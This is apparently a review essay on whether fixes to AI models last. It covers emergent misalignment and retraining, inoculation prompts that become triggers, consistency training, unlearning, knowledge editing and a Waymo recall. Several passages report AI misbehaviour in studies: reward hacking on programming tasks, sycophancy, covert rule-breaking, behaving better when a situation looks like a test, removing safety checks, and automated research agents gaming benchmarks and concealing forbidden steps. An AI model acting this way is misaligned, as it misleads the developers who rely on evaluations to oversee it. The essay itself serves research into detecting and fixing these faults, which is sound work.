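Removing some of the bad data reduces misalignment on average, but not necessarily on every question. On one question, which offers the model a single wish, GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding prompt fell at some points as the share of insecure code rose. The researchers trained six copies at three of the proportions to check that this wasn't noise.

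### Training on good examples afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late can retrain the misaligned model on good data, and this seems to take very little data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% on their version of the test, which has 44 questions and a stricter grader. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though health is unrelated to code.

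Dubiński and colleagues retrained with up to 10,000 good conversations. After the full 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. Under the coding prompt, it still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions, and the average rate across all eight was 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed some misalignment after about 43,000 good examples.

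In these results, the fix is incomplete but works much better than dilution. Both experiments used the same insecure code and the same kind of good conversations. The rate under the coding prompt was 22.3% for GPT-4o when insecure code made up a fifth of a single mixture, and 0.41% when the good data came afterwards. The comparison is rough because the amounts of data differed, but a gap this wide suggests that the order of training matters a great deal.

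Wang and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into millions of features, many of which a person can interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on text from morally dubious characters. Artificially raising its activity made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it reduced misbehaviour in misaligned models, so the feature helps cause the misbehaviour.

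After retraining on health advice, the toxic persona feature was less active but had not returned to its original level. The retrained model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The main score reached zero within 35 training steps, but some other kinds of misbehaviour took much longer to fade, and a few had not returned to normal after 180 steps, so a developer who stopped when the main score reached zero would have stopped too early.

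The same feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the score was still 0%. Dubiński's team found misalignment at the same proportion by changing the prompt. The two groups used different mixtures and different tests, so the matching 5% figure may be a coincidence, but in both cases the ordinary score was the last measurement to change.

Something similar happened in more realistic training at Anthropic. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-like prompts then brought misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. The model's good behaviour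 depended on the conversation being of the kind that the safety training covered.

Models that cheat can also pass the standard test without any repair. Wang and colleagues found that versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% for misalignment. But both were more likely than ordinary versions to claim results from tools they could not use and to remove safety checks when this helped with the task.

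### Presenting the bad behaviour as permitted

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in the training data but keeps the bad answers. The developer adds an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, such as a statement that cheating is allowed on this task. The instruction is meant to account for the behaviour, so that the model can learn it without becoming worse in general. The developer leaves the instruction out at release.

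The instruction may become a trigger for misbehavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt describing the assistant as malicious. Unsurprisingly, the copies misbehaved under that prompt. But they also misbehaved under prompts that called for honesty or truth-seeking, while the original GPT-4.1 and copies trained on secure code did not.

Betley and colleagues missed a related result in the first study of emergent misalignment. They had trained a comparison group on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They found no broad misalignment and concluded that the stated purpose had prevented it. When Dubiński's team wrapped the eight test questions in similar classroom language, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The earlier conclusion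 therefore holds for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4.1.

In the most extreme case, the training data included 90 questions answered as Adolf Hitler would have answered. Without inoculation, the resulting models gave his name as their own in 31% of replies. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models when there was no system prompt. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at substantial rates, probably because it shared so many words with the inoculation prompt.

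Not every trigger came from inoculation, since a system prompt asking for funny role-play raised the rate to 69% in models that had not been inoculated. The wording of the inoculation prompt also made a large difference. With another wording, the persona returned only when the researchers used that prompt or a close paraphrase, and removing a single word sometimes prevented it.

Anthropic has begun using inoculation in training Claude, so it matters how far these results carry over. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in their reinforcement learning experiments. They tested the models without the inoculation prompt, which is reasonable if users will never see it, but this doesn't show how the models would respond to similar prompts.

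Their training differed from most of these experiments in two ways that seem to help. Models in reinforcement learning learn from their own answers, and Anthropic's models wrote out their reasoning first. Dubiński and colleagues tried both separately, on models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions:

- GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of questions under the inoculation prompt when it had learned from its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. Opposite or merely similar prompts no longer had any effect. Learning from its own answers did not reliably help Qwen3-32B.
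- DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning. Part of this gain came from the format, because examples with the reasoning cut out but its markers left in place already brought the rate down to 6.3%.

These experiments use supervised examples to imitate parts of reinforcement learning. None of the studies has yet looked for such triggers in a model that went through the full process.

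### When a fix for one fault strengthens another

The tests so far looked for the fault the developer was trying to remove. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, looked at several faults before and after the same kind of retraining. Consistency training teaches a model to agree with itself, for example across repeated attempts or differently worded questions. It appeals to developers because it needs few or no human labels, but a model can be consistently wrong.

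The researchers, both at the UK AI Security Institute, deliberately gave open models one of four faults, applied one of seven consistency methods, and then measured the fault again. Five of the methods turn the model's own answers into new training examples. The other two train it to ignore misleading cues in a prompt, either in its answers or in its internal activity.

| Fault | Runs in which the fault became less common | Average change when training on internal activity | Average change when training on answers |
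|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem, became more common in most runs. Someone who tested only for cheating or emergent misalignment would have considered the training a success.

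One possible cause is the way the method selects answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic, and the method generates three answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If sycophantic answers always score higher than the others, the chance of keeping one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If they always score lower, the chance is 0.3³, or about 3%. If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the chance stays at 30%. Africa and Mani prove that, in general, selection makes a fault more common when higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it.

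But the relationship they measured was usually close to flat, and the method often reduced cheating just as well with only one answer to choose from. They conclude that most of the effect comes from retraining on text the model has produced in a new way, whichever answer the method keeps. Sycophancy may be an exception, because some of the methods that select or rewrite answers increased it, while plain retraining on the model's own answers did not.

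The increase was also concentrated in base models. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, but fell by 0.2 points in versions that had already gone through assistant training. So the result is more a warning about the order of training steps than a prediction about finished assistants. Earlier work found that one of the methods reduces sycophancy in ordinary models, whose answers are mostly sound to begin with.

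Consistency training also increased compliance with harmful requests, a fault that the researchers had not planted. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures such compliance, rose from 0.003 before the training to 0.113 afterwards, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. The level is still low, but such a uniform change is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who ran this test only before consistency training would have missed the increase. Africa and Mani therefore recommend testing both before and after consistency training.

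Even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model give more misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues tested an internal version of GPT-4o without safety training. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and about half of those recommended suicide to people asking about ordinary problems. Fine-tuning it on benign answers written by people as much as tripled the rate of misaligned answers. They did not find out how common this is in other models.

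### Models that may recognise a test

A retrained model can also get a good score because it behaves well when its input looks like a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, when they trained OpenAI models not to act covertly. Covert actions include secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught the models to reason from written principles before acting. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks.

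However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Schoen and colleagues found that awareness of being tested lowered the rate of covert actions and lack of awareness raised it, so they could not rule out that part of the drop after retraining came from the models recognising the tests.

As an invented example, suppose the trained model acts covertly in 0.2% of the cases it takes for tests and in 2% of the others. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 0.4%. If it mistakes only 5% of real tasks for tests, the rate in use is about 1.9%, roughly five times as high. That would still be a large improvement on 13%, but a developer relying on the measured rate would expect one covert action in 250 tasks and get one in about 50. The gap in recognition is plausible because models showed a similar one in OpenAI's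 replay study.

Test recognition and conditional misalignment are different problems, though both can produce better results in testing than in use. The eight standard questions look equally artificial with or without the Python template, so if a model fails only with the template, test recognition can hardly explain its good behaviour without it. Making the questions more realistic would not necessarily reveal such a model's fault, because the prompt also has to contain the right cue.

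Schoen and colleagues propose checking whether this kind of training works on tasks far from the training data, how awareness of being tested affects the results, and whether the training works on a model that already has a hidden bad goal. In the third check, the training largely stopped models from pursuing such a goal, although further probing still found misbehaviour. The StrongREJECT results are a reason to add a fourth check, whether the effects last through a further round of ordinary training.

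### Fixes designed by automated researchers

AI agents make much more extensive testing possible. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open models to remove ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one in about 30 minutes on a single chip, and saw the result's scores on three to five benchmarks.

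An agent that can make 150 attempts at a benchmark will probably find something that scores well on it, whether or not it improves the model. Chen and colleagues took several precautions against this. Their overall score is a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. They also held back another benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-ranked method beat the original model on it for all ten faults. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, a system that holds adversarial conversations with a model, over one, three and five turns. The methods did better than the original model in almost every case. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

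When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This fits the other studies, since training on a narrow set of examples, good or bad, can produce behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Using several benchmarks with different formats makes such narrow improvement less likely.

The precautions against cheating were necessary, as monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. The researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some concealed a step that broke the rules.

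These tests all measure how widely an improvement applies, not whether it would survive another round of training for an unrelated purpose. The check on general ability could also miss a small loss, much like the 3% drop in Claude Code, because it rejected a method only if the new model's whole 95% confidence interval lay below the original model's score range on one of three tests.

Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks partly because a fixed measurement makes automated research safer to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers what happens when such research contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model they have failed to align. Conditional misalignment is one way this could happen even with a clear benchmark, because the score can be correct for every question asked and still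 provide little evidence of how the model behaves in a format that nobody tried.

### Artificial experiments and the harm that remains

Most of these models are artificial. No developer sets out to train an assistant on thousands of insecure programs or poisonous recipes, and Dubiński and colleagues call their own setting a toy one. They used small rounds of supervised fine-tuning rather than the long reinforcement learning behind current models. The questions are artificial too. Few programmers ask a coding assistant what it would do as ruler of the world, so a rate of 22.3% on such questions is not an estimate of how often a programmer would receive a harmful answer.

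The objection is weaker against the dilution experiments than against the others, because real training data come from many teams and suppliers in many formats, and a developer might overlook a few bad examples in one distinctive format. But evidence about realistic amounts is missing, and an effect at 5% does not establish one at 0.01%. The results from Anthropic's reinforcement learning are the best reason to take the pattern seriously outside the laboratory, because the setting was close to the company's real training and misbehaviour remained in agentic work, which is how many people now use these models.

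The fixes do usually reduce harm. The original misbehaviour rates for GPT-4o trained only on insecure code were 20% on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that evoke programming. If a tenth of all prompts were of the second kind, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 65%, or 24.5%. With the diluted data, the two rates were 0.4% and 22.3%, which would give an overall rate of about 2.6%. (The two studies used different coding prompts, so this is only an illustration.) The fix would have removed roughly nine-tenths of the misbehaviour, and a developer would be right to prefer it to doing nothing. But the standard test would have led that developer to expect a rate of at most 0.4%, less than a sixth of the true rate.

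The error grows with the share of prompts that resemble the bad data. That share may be small for a general chatbot, but it could be most prompts for a coding assistant built on the same model, which would make the standard score nearly irrelevant. A developer who knows what the bad data looked like can easily write a few test prompts in the same format. Otherwise, the developer would have to test the model on a broad range of real prompts, for instance by replaying recent traffic, or check internal signs such as the toxic persona feature, which researchers have so far tried mainly on models whose fault they already knew.

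## Editing facts in a model and removing knowledge from it

Retraining can change behaviour that the developer didn't mean to change. Knowledge editing is meant to change only a model's answer to one question, by altering a small part of its weights (the stored numbers that determine its output). For example, if a model gives the wrong answer when asked who Grete Stern was married to, an edit should make it answer "Horacio Coppola" and ideally change nothing else. A developer can check the new answer at once, but that check is a poor guide to how well the edit works in ordinary use or after further changes.

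### How an edit works and how researchers score it

The best-known methods first locate the layers of the model that matter most for the fact, then edit them. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, part of such a layer works roughly like a lookup table. The model turns the subject, "Grete Stern", into a list of numbers called a key, k. A matrix of weights, W, turns the key into another list of numbers, the value v, which influences the answer. The method calculates a value that makes "Horacio Coppola" likely, then looks for a change Δ to the weights that gives

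(W + Δ)k = v

while altering the values of a sample of other keys as little as possible. ROME does this for one fact in a single layer. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one batch. AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave the sampled keys' values almost untouched.

Keys overlap, so an edit can affect facts outside the sample. The simplest Δ that satisfies the equation moves the value of another key k′ by a fraction (k·k′)/(k·k) of the distance it moves v. If that fraction is 1%, one edit does no noticeable harm. But the shifts from a thousand such edits add up to ten times the distance a single edit moves v if they all point the same way, and to about a third of that distance if they point in random directions.

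Researchers usually score an edit straight away on three measures:

- *Efficacy*, or reliability: the model gives the new answer to the edited question.
- *Generalisation*: it also gives the new answer to a paraphrase, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"
- *Locality*, or specificity: its answers to other questions, such as when the clock tower in London was built, stay the same.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, follow a common convention and count an edit as effective if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model that gives the new answer a probability of 2% and the old one 1% would pass, although it would probably say something else. Gupta et al. also found that about 70% of the facts successfully edited as questions did not come up when the model had to complete a sentence. One edited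 model answered 1904 when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

### A realistic test of single edits

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built a test called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three widely used question-answering datasets. They edited models to correct wrong answers to these questions, one edit at a time, and then asked the questions again the way researchers normally test question answering. With Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, whereas earlier studies had reported about 96%.

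The gap comes far more from how the test works than from which questions it uses. Under the usual editing test, three models averaged 95.6% on both QAEdit and zsRE, an established benchmark. Under the realistic test, they averaged 38.9% on QAEdit and 43.8% on zsRE.

The usual test of an edited model differs from real use partly because of teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer's earlier words as it writes. If the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with "Juan", the test replaces this with "Horacio" before asking for the next word, and the model can still get credit for "Coppola". A real user can't supply that help. The test also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides anything the model adds afterwards.

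Yang and colleagues changed these conditions separately for five methods on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 questions. The rows below show their results averaged over the methods, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the test | Average success |
|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 97.1% |
| Put instructions before the question | 80.5% |
| Stop feeding in the correct earlier words | 61.3% |
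| Have a language model judge the answer, instead of counting matching words | 54.5% |
| Let the model decide where to stop | 34.4% |

In this order, teacher forcing accounts for 19 of the 63 points lost, but its share depends on the other conditions. Without the instructions, removing teacher forcing lowers the score by only 4 points, while letting the model decide where to stop lowers it by 61. The instructions seem to help models finish their answers, so the length cut hides less of the loss when the instructions are present.

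The failures hidden by the length cut vary in seriousness. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, which is annoying but not misleading. Another produced the misleading claim that April Fools' Day "ends at noon on April 2nd". The success rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure. Both faults were present immediately after the edit but were discovered late.

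### How later edits affect earlier ones

Developers need to make many edits to keep a model up to date, and Gupta and colleagues were among the first to examine the effects of doing so. When they used ROME to edit GPT-J and GPT2-XL, new edits almost always worked at first, but a slowly growing share of earlier ones failed. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model abruptly lost nearly all its earlier edits. With MEMIT, editing one fact at a time in GPT-J, this abrupt loss came at about 1,400 edits.

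The two collapses had different causes. With ROME, a single edit triggered the collapse, and it crippled the model even when the researchers made it first. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. The collapse therefore came from a rare fault in the method that more independent trials would expose, rather than from accumulated edits. With MEMIT, the edit that triggered the collapse did no such damage on its own, so accumulation is the better explanation.

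Yang and colleagues repeated their realistic test after 1,000 successive edits. FT-M, which fine-tunes a small part of the model for each fact, still succeeded 40.5% of the time on average, but the average for the other methods was below 5% on every model. FT-M also damaged other knowledge, and Llama-3-8b kept only 0.4% of its answers to unrelated questions. With GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module, Llama-3-8b kept all of those answers but gave only about 2% of the new ones.

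Final scores like these cannot show when an edit stopped working. In *ForgetBench* (2026), Gu, Zhang and colleagues applied up to 500 edits and retested all the earlier ones after every ten. They define an edit's age as the number of edits made since, and the half-life as the age at which accuracy has fallen to half its starting level. The table gives their results for AlphaEdit on isolated facts, such as an invented person's age.

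| Model | New edits correct | Half-life, in later edits | Accuracy on paraphrases, compared with original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 56% | 39 | −5 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98% | 236 | −16 points |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 92% | 452 | −56 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 100% | over 500 | −93 points |

Edits made with the same method on models of similar size had half-lives that differed by a factor of more than ten. A developer could have predicted from the success of new edits which of the two Llama models would keep them longer. But Llama-3.1 did slightly better than Qwen on new edits and lost them almost twice as fast.

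The edits that lasted longest also generalised least to new wording. On DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on paraphrases was 93 points lower than on the original wording, so it was at most 7%. This resembles conditional misalignment in reverse, since the good behaviour depends on a familiar prompt. The small gap on Llama-3 is weak evidence that its edits generalised, because accuracy on its earlier edits averaged only 27.5% even in the original wording. The paraphrase scores are not broken down by how long ago each edit was made, so they cannot show whether the model forgot the paraphrases or never learned them.

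Half-lives can also mislead when a method's edits rarely work to begin with. WISE, another method, had a half-life of 82 edits on Llama-3.1, but only 2% of its new edits were correct. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates forgetting from initial failure by comparing the earliest and latest quarters of a long series of edits. Three methods based on fine-tuning did considerably better on the latest quarter, which indicates forgetting. WISE did about equally badly on both, so its later edits were failing too.

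### Methods that lasted longer

Editing many facts together works much better than editing them in sequence. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues with Llama-3-8B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 successive edits, whereas batch editing still worked at 10,000. Their analysis suggests that the difference comes from how far the edits can move the weights. The upper bound on this movement grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods like MEMIT, which ignore earlier edits. It grows logarithmically for methods like AlphaEdit, which take earlier keys into account, and does not grow for a batch. An upper bound describes only the worst case, but the ranking matches the experiment.

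Liu and colleagues then show how to get the batch result from edits that arrive one at a time. Their rule can be written as

new W = W + λ(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

Here v − Wk is the gap between the value the new fact needs and the value the current weights produce, and λ sets how strongly the method favours new facts. A is a running record of all the keys so far, and it stays the same size however many edits there are. If earlier edits have already moved the weights part of the way, the method makes only the remaining change. The equivalence is mathematically exact, but rounding errors can build up in practice.

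Other methods protect different parts of the model. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues link a model's general abilities to a few dominant directions in its weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Their method, REVIVE, shields those directions and improved results in series of up to 20,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) puts new facts into a memory component and retests all earlier edits at regular intervals, up to 5,000 edits. Success rates stayed high on both the edited questions and reworded versions of them. These tests are long for the field, but a method that holds up over thousands of edits of the same kind may still fail after a different kind of change, such as fine-tuning.

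### General ability and the use of evidence

Edits can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the edited facts, and this damage may appear only after many edits. Gupta and colleagues tested their edited models on four ordinary language tasks, including judging whether a review is positive. With ROME, scores declined slowly, then collapsed at the same point as the model's recall of earlier edits. With MEMIT, GPT2-XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it reached that point.

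A model can collapse completely and still score well on the usual editing measures. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with several methods and tested the models on MMLU, a general test with four options per question. Three of the five combinations of model and method scored about 25%, no better than guessing, but their edit success was still 100%. One of the three was AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, a version of the model on which it had looked very durable in *ForgetBench*. If a test only compares the probabilities of two answers, a model that has stopped working can still pass by giving the new answer the higher probability.

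Some of Anand's edited models kept their general ability but became worse at using documents. One method, a cautious form of fine-tuning that edits one fact at a time, left the MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%. Anand then asked the model about unedited facts and gave it a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% afterwards. With MEMIT, accuracy fell to 45.4%, although the MMLU score dropped by only about two points.

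Random changes of the same size to the same layers had almost no effect on a related measure of how well the model's confidence tracked its accuracy, so the damage seems specific to editing. The document test was unusually hard because every question came with conflicting sources. The study is also a preprint by a single researcher, and on a second model the size of the effect varied more than threefold with the order of the edits. Still, it identifies a loss that neither the three editing measures nor a general exam would detect.

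### Fine-tuning a model after editing it

Many companies fine-tune models, often without knowing which facts somebody has edited. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models and then fine-tuned them on commonsense or multi-step questions, testing 254 configurations. The edits generally decayed, but by very different amounts. After AlphaEdit made 1,000 edits to Llama 2, their success rate was 93.2%. Two lightweight forms of fine-tuning reduced it to about 51%, and full fine-tuning reduced it to 24.4%. When MEMIT made 1,000 edits to GPT-J, full fine-tuning reduced their success rate only from 99.1% to 98.7%.

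When fine-tuning erased an edit, the model did not always return to its original answer. One model originally placed the engraver Laurent Cars in Paris, then in Philadelphia after editing, and in London after fine-tuning. A few edits that had failed at first began to work after fine-tuning, perhaps because it removed other edits that were interfering with them. Such gains can offset losses in the average success rate, so a developer needs to track individual edits.

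Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts the model had learned in its original training. They chose facts the model was originally very confident about, edited some and left the others alone. About 80% of the untouched facts survived editing, and none of four kinds of fine-tuning changed that figure much. Edited facts were generally lost more often, though how often depended on the method and the training data. Fine-tuning can therefore remove an edit without damaging the model's knowledge in general.

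Wen and Zhang protected edits by keeping the edited layer fixed during fine-tuning. When they trained only the last few of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, edited facts survived as well as unedited ones. Cheng and colleagues found that a similar precaution backfired in Llama 2. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, edit success was 90.6% when they fine-tuned every layer, but 60.3% when they fine-tuned only the unedited layers. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each. Wen and Zhang had edited a single layer, usually for one fact, so their method may not work for large sets of edits spread across layers.

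### Removing knowledge or only hiding it

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as private information. Some methods train the model to make the unwanted text less likely, some disturb its internal activity when the subject comes up, and others train it on wrong answers. All of these can stop a model from answering a question, but the information may still be in its weights.

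Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is truly gone, the weights would look the same whichever year was correct. In their notation,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ stands for the original weights, U is the unlearning process and I measures how much one thing reveals about another.

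Nobody can rerun history with a different founding date, so they use an indirect test. For a set of twentieth-century events and their years, it works like this:

1. Divide the events into five groups at random, and apply unlearning to all five.
2. Retrain the model on four groups, with the correct years.
3. Test it on the fifth.

Knowing the year of one event should not help anyone guess the exact year of an unrelated one. If accuracy on the fifth group jumps after retraining on the other groups, the retraining cannot have taught the model those answers, so the unlearning had only hidden them. Deeb and Roger divided this accuracy by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. When they limited the damage to other abilities, the ratio was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tried on facts from the models' original training.

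The results were different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly before unlearning them. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2% after the same retraining, mostly by guessing among the options. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is about what complete removal would produce. Facts from recent fine-tuning may be easier to remove, so a developer who tests unlearning only on such facts could be too optimistic about removing others.

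This test can show that information is still in a model, but low accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the information is gone. Retraining works by undoing a general tendency to withhold a type of fact. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on four groups of facts might not recover the fifth. Deeb and Roger tried to make the test fail by training a model to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining, so the test still detected the hidden information in that case.

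### Compression and ordinary fine-tuning

Hidden knowledge can return even when no one is trying to recover it. Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights, a process called quantization, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) explains that unlearning can change the weights so little that rounding erases the changes.

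Compression to 4 bits is a harder test of unlearning than compression to 8 bits, partly because coarser rounding can erase small changes to a model's weights. The unlearning method in *TULIP* (2026), for example, held up under paraphrased questions and 8-bit compression but weakened at 4 bits. In a simplified compression scheme that allows only evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52. With 4 bits there are 16 possible values, and both numbers round to 0.467, so the change disappears. With 8 bits there are 256, and the two numbers round to 0.498 and 0.522, so most of the change remains distinguishable.

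Several newer methods did better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no evident recovery at 4 or 8 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for a solution that still works when the weights change slightly. With its method, the compressed model's results stayed close to the uncompressed model's on a news test with LLaMA2-7B.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) concludes that its method keeps memorisation low after 4-bit compression, but its results show some recovery on news articles. After compression, the score for reproducing news text word for word rose from 1.1 to 5.8, and the score for knowing the content rose from 19.4 to 28.8. On books, the scores for unwanted knowledge did not rise.

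*RepSelect* (2026) combines compression with ordinary fine-tuning. Its tests used three training strengths and 282 documents, which were either on the same general subject as the removed knowledge or unrelated to it. Neither compression nor this fine-tuning raised the probability of the removed answers by more than 0.1 points. This is good evidence about accidental recovery, but the strongest test for every method was still fine-tuning on material closer to what had been removed.

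Another approach avoids the rounding problem by leaving the weights unchanged. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* alters the model's internal activity as it answers, and its overall scores at 4 and 8 bits were within 0.01 of each other in five of six settings. But *K-Bench* (2026) notes that methods of this type may suppress an answer while leaving the knowledge in place. This method suppresses answers durably, but someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without it.

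### When retraining is a fair test

Retraining a model on the facts it was supposed to lose is usually too severe a test of removal, because almost any model can learn a fact it is taught, even one it never knew. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) retrains 150 unlearned models with one full pass through the removed data. This can help compare models or ways of measuring knowledge, but a high score afterwards does not by itself show that the model still had the knowledge before retraining.

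A reference model makes such a test fairer. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) trains the unlearned model and a model that never saw the removed data on the same examples, on the same schedule. Suppose the first model's accuracy rises from 25% to 90% and the second's from 25% to 85%. Most of the rise is then new learning, and only the five-point difference suggests hidden knowledge. If the second model had reached only 40%, the first model's 90% would be strong evidence that unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge. Training a reference model is practical in a small experiment but very expensive for a large commercial model, so Deeb and Roger's independent facts are an attractive substitute.

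Too much retraining can also make unlearning look more effective than it is. In the *RepSelect* tests, the largest training steps destroyed the model, and a ruined model can't produce the targeted information even if unlearning failed to remove it. Researchers therefore need to check the model's general ability after retraining as well as before it.

The right test also depends on what the developer has promised and who controls the weights. If a company promises to delete someone's private information, it is fair to test for hidden knowledge, because merely suppressing the information would break the promise. If the company only wants its own chatbot to stop reciting a book, and users can't alter the model, suppression may be enough. The company should then test the exact compressed version it plans to release and repeat the test after its own updates. A company that publishes its weights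 should expect others to compress and fine-tune the model, so a reasonable minimum is that the fix survives both. The same minimum applies to edited facts, but a fair test fine-tunes the model on unrelated questions, since training it on the old answer would be another edit.

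## Driving software: the Waymo school-bus recall and the Tesla Autopilot recall

Researchers can ask a language model the same question before and after an edit, but a driverless car rarely meets the same school bus in the same traffic twice, so outsiders have to judge a fix to its software mostly from recorded incidents. In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, updated its cars to stop them driving past school buses that were loading or unloading children. A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. This doesn't prove that the update failed, since the cars had also spent far more time on the road with the update than they had with the fault before it.

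### The August release and the November remedy

A school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off. In Texas, where many of the incidents happened, other drivers must stop and stay stopped while the signals are active. Waymo's cars had features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.

In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which it declared the defect. The older features had not caused this problem before the release. As with the length limit in Claude Code, the fault came from a combination, here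 of the new predictions and the older features, so a test of either part alone could have missed it.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo began installing the correction on 5 November and finished on 17 November.

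The new software prioritises waiting for a bus with active signals over keeping out of other vehicles' way. It also improves the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways, which Waymo did not specify. Waymo reported "successful validation" before the rollout but did not describe the tests. Replaying the known incidents with the new software would be a good way to check that the cars no longer made this particular mistake, but a poor way to find other reasons they might pass a bus.

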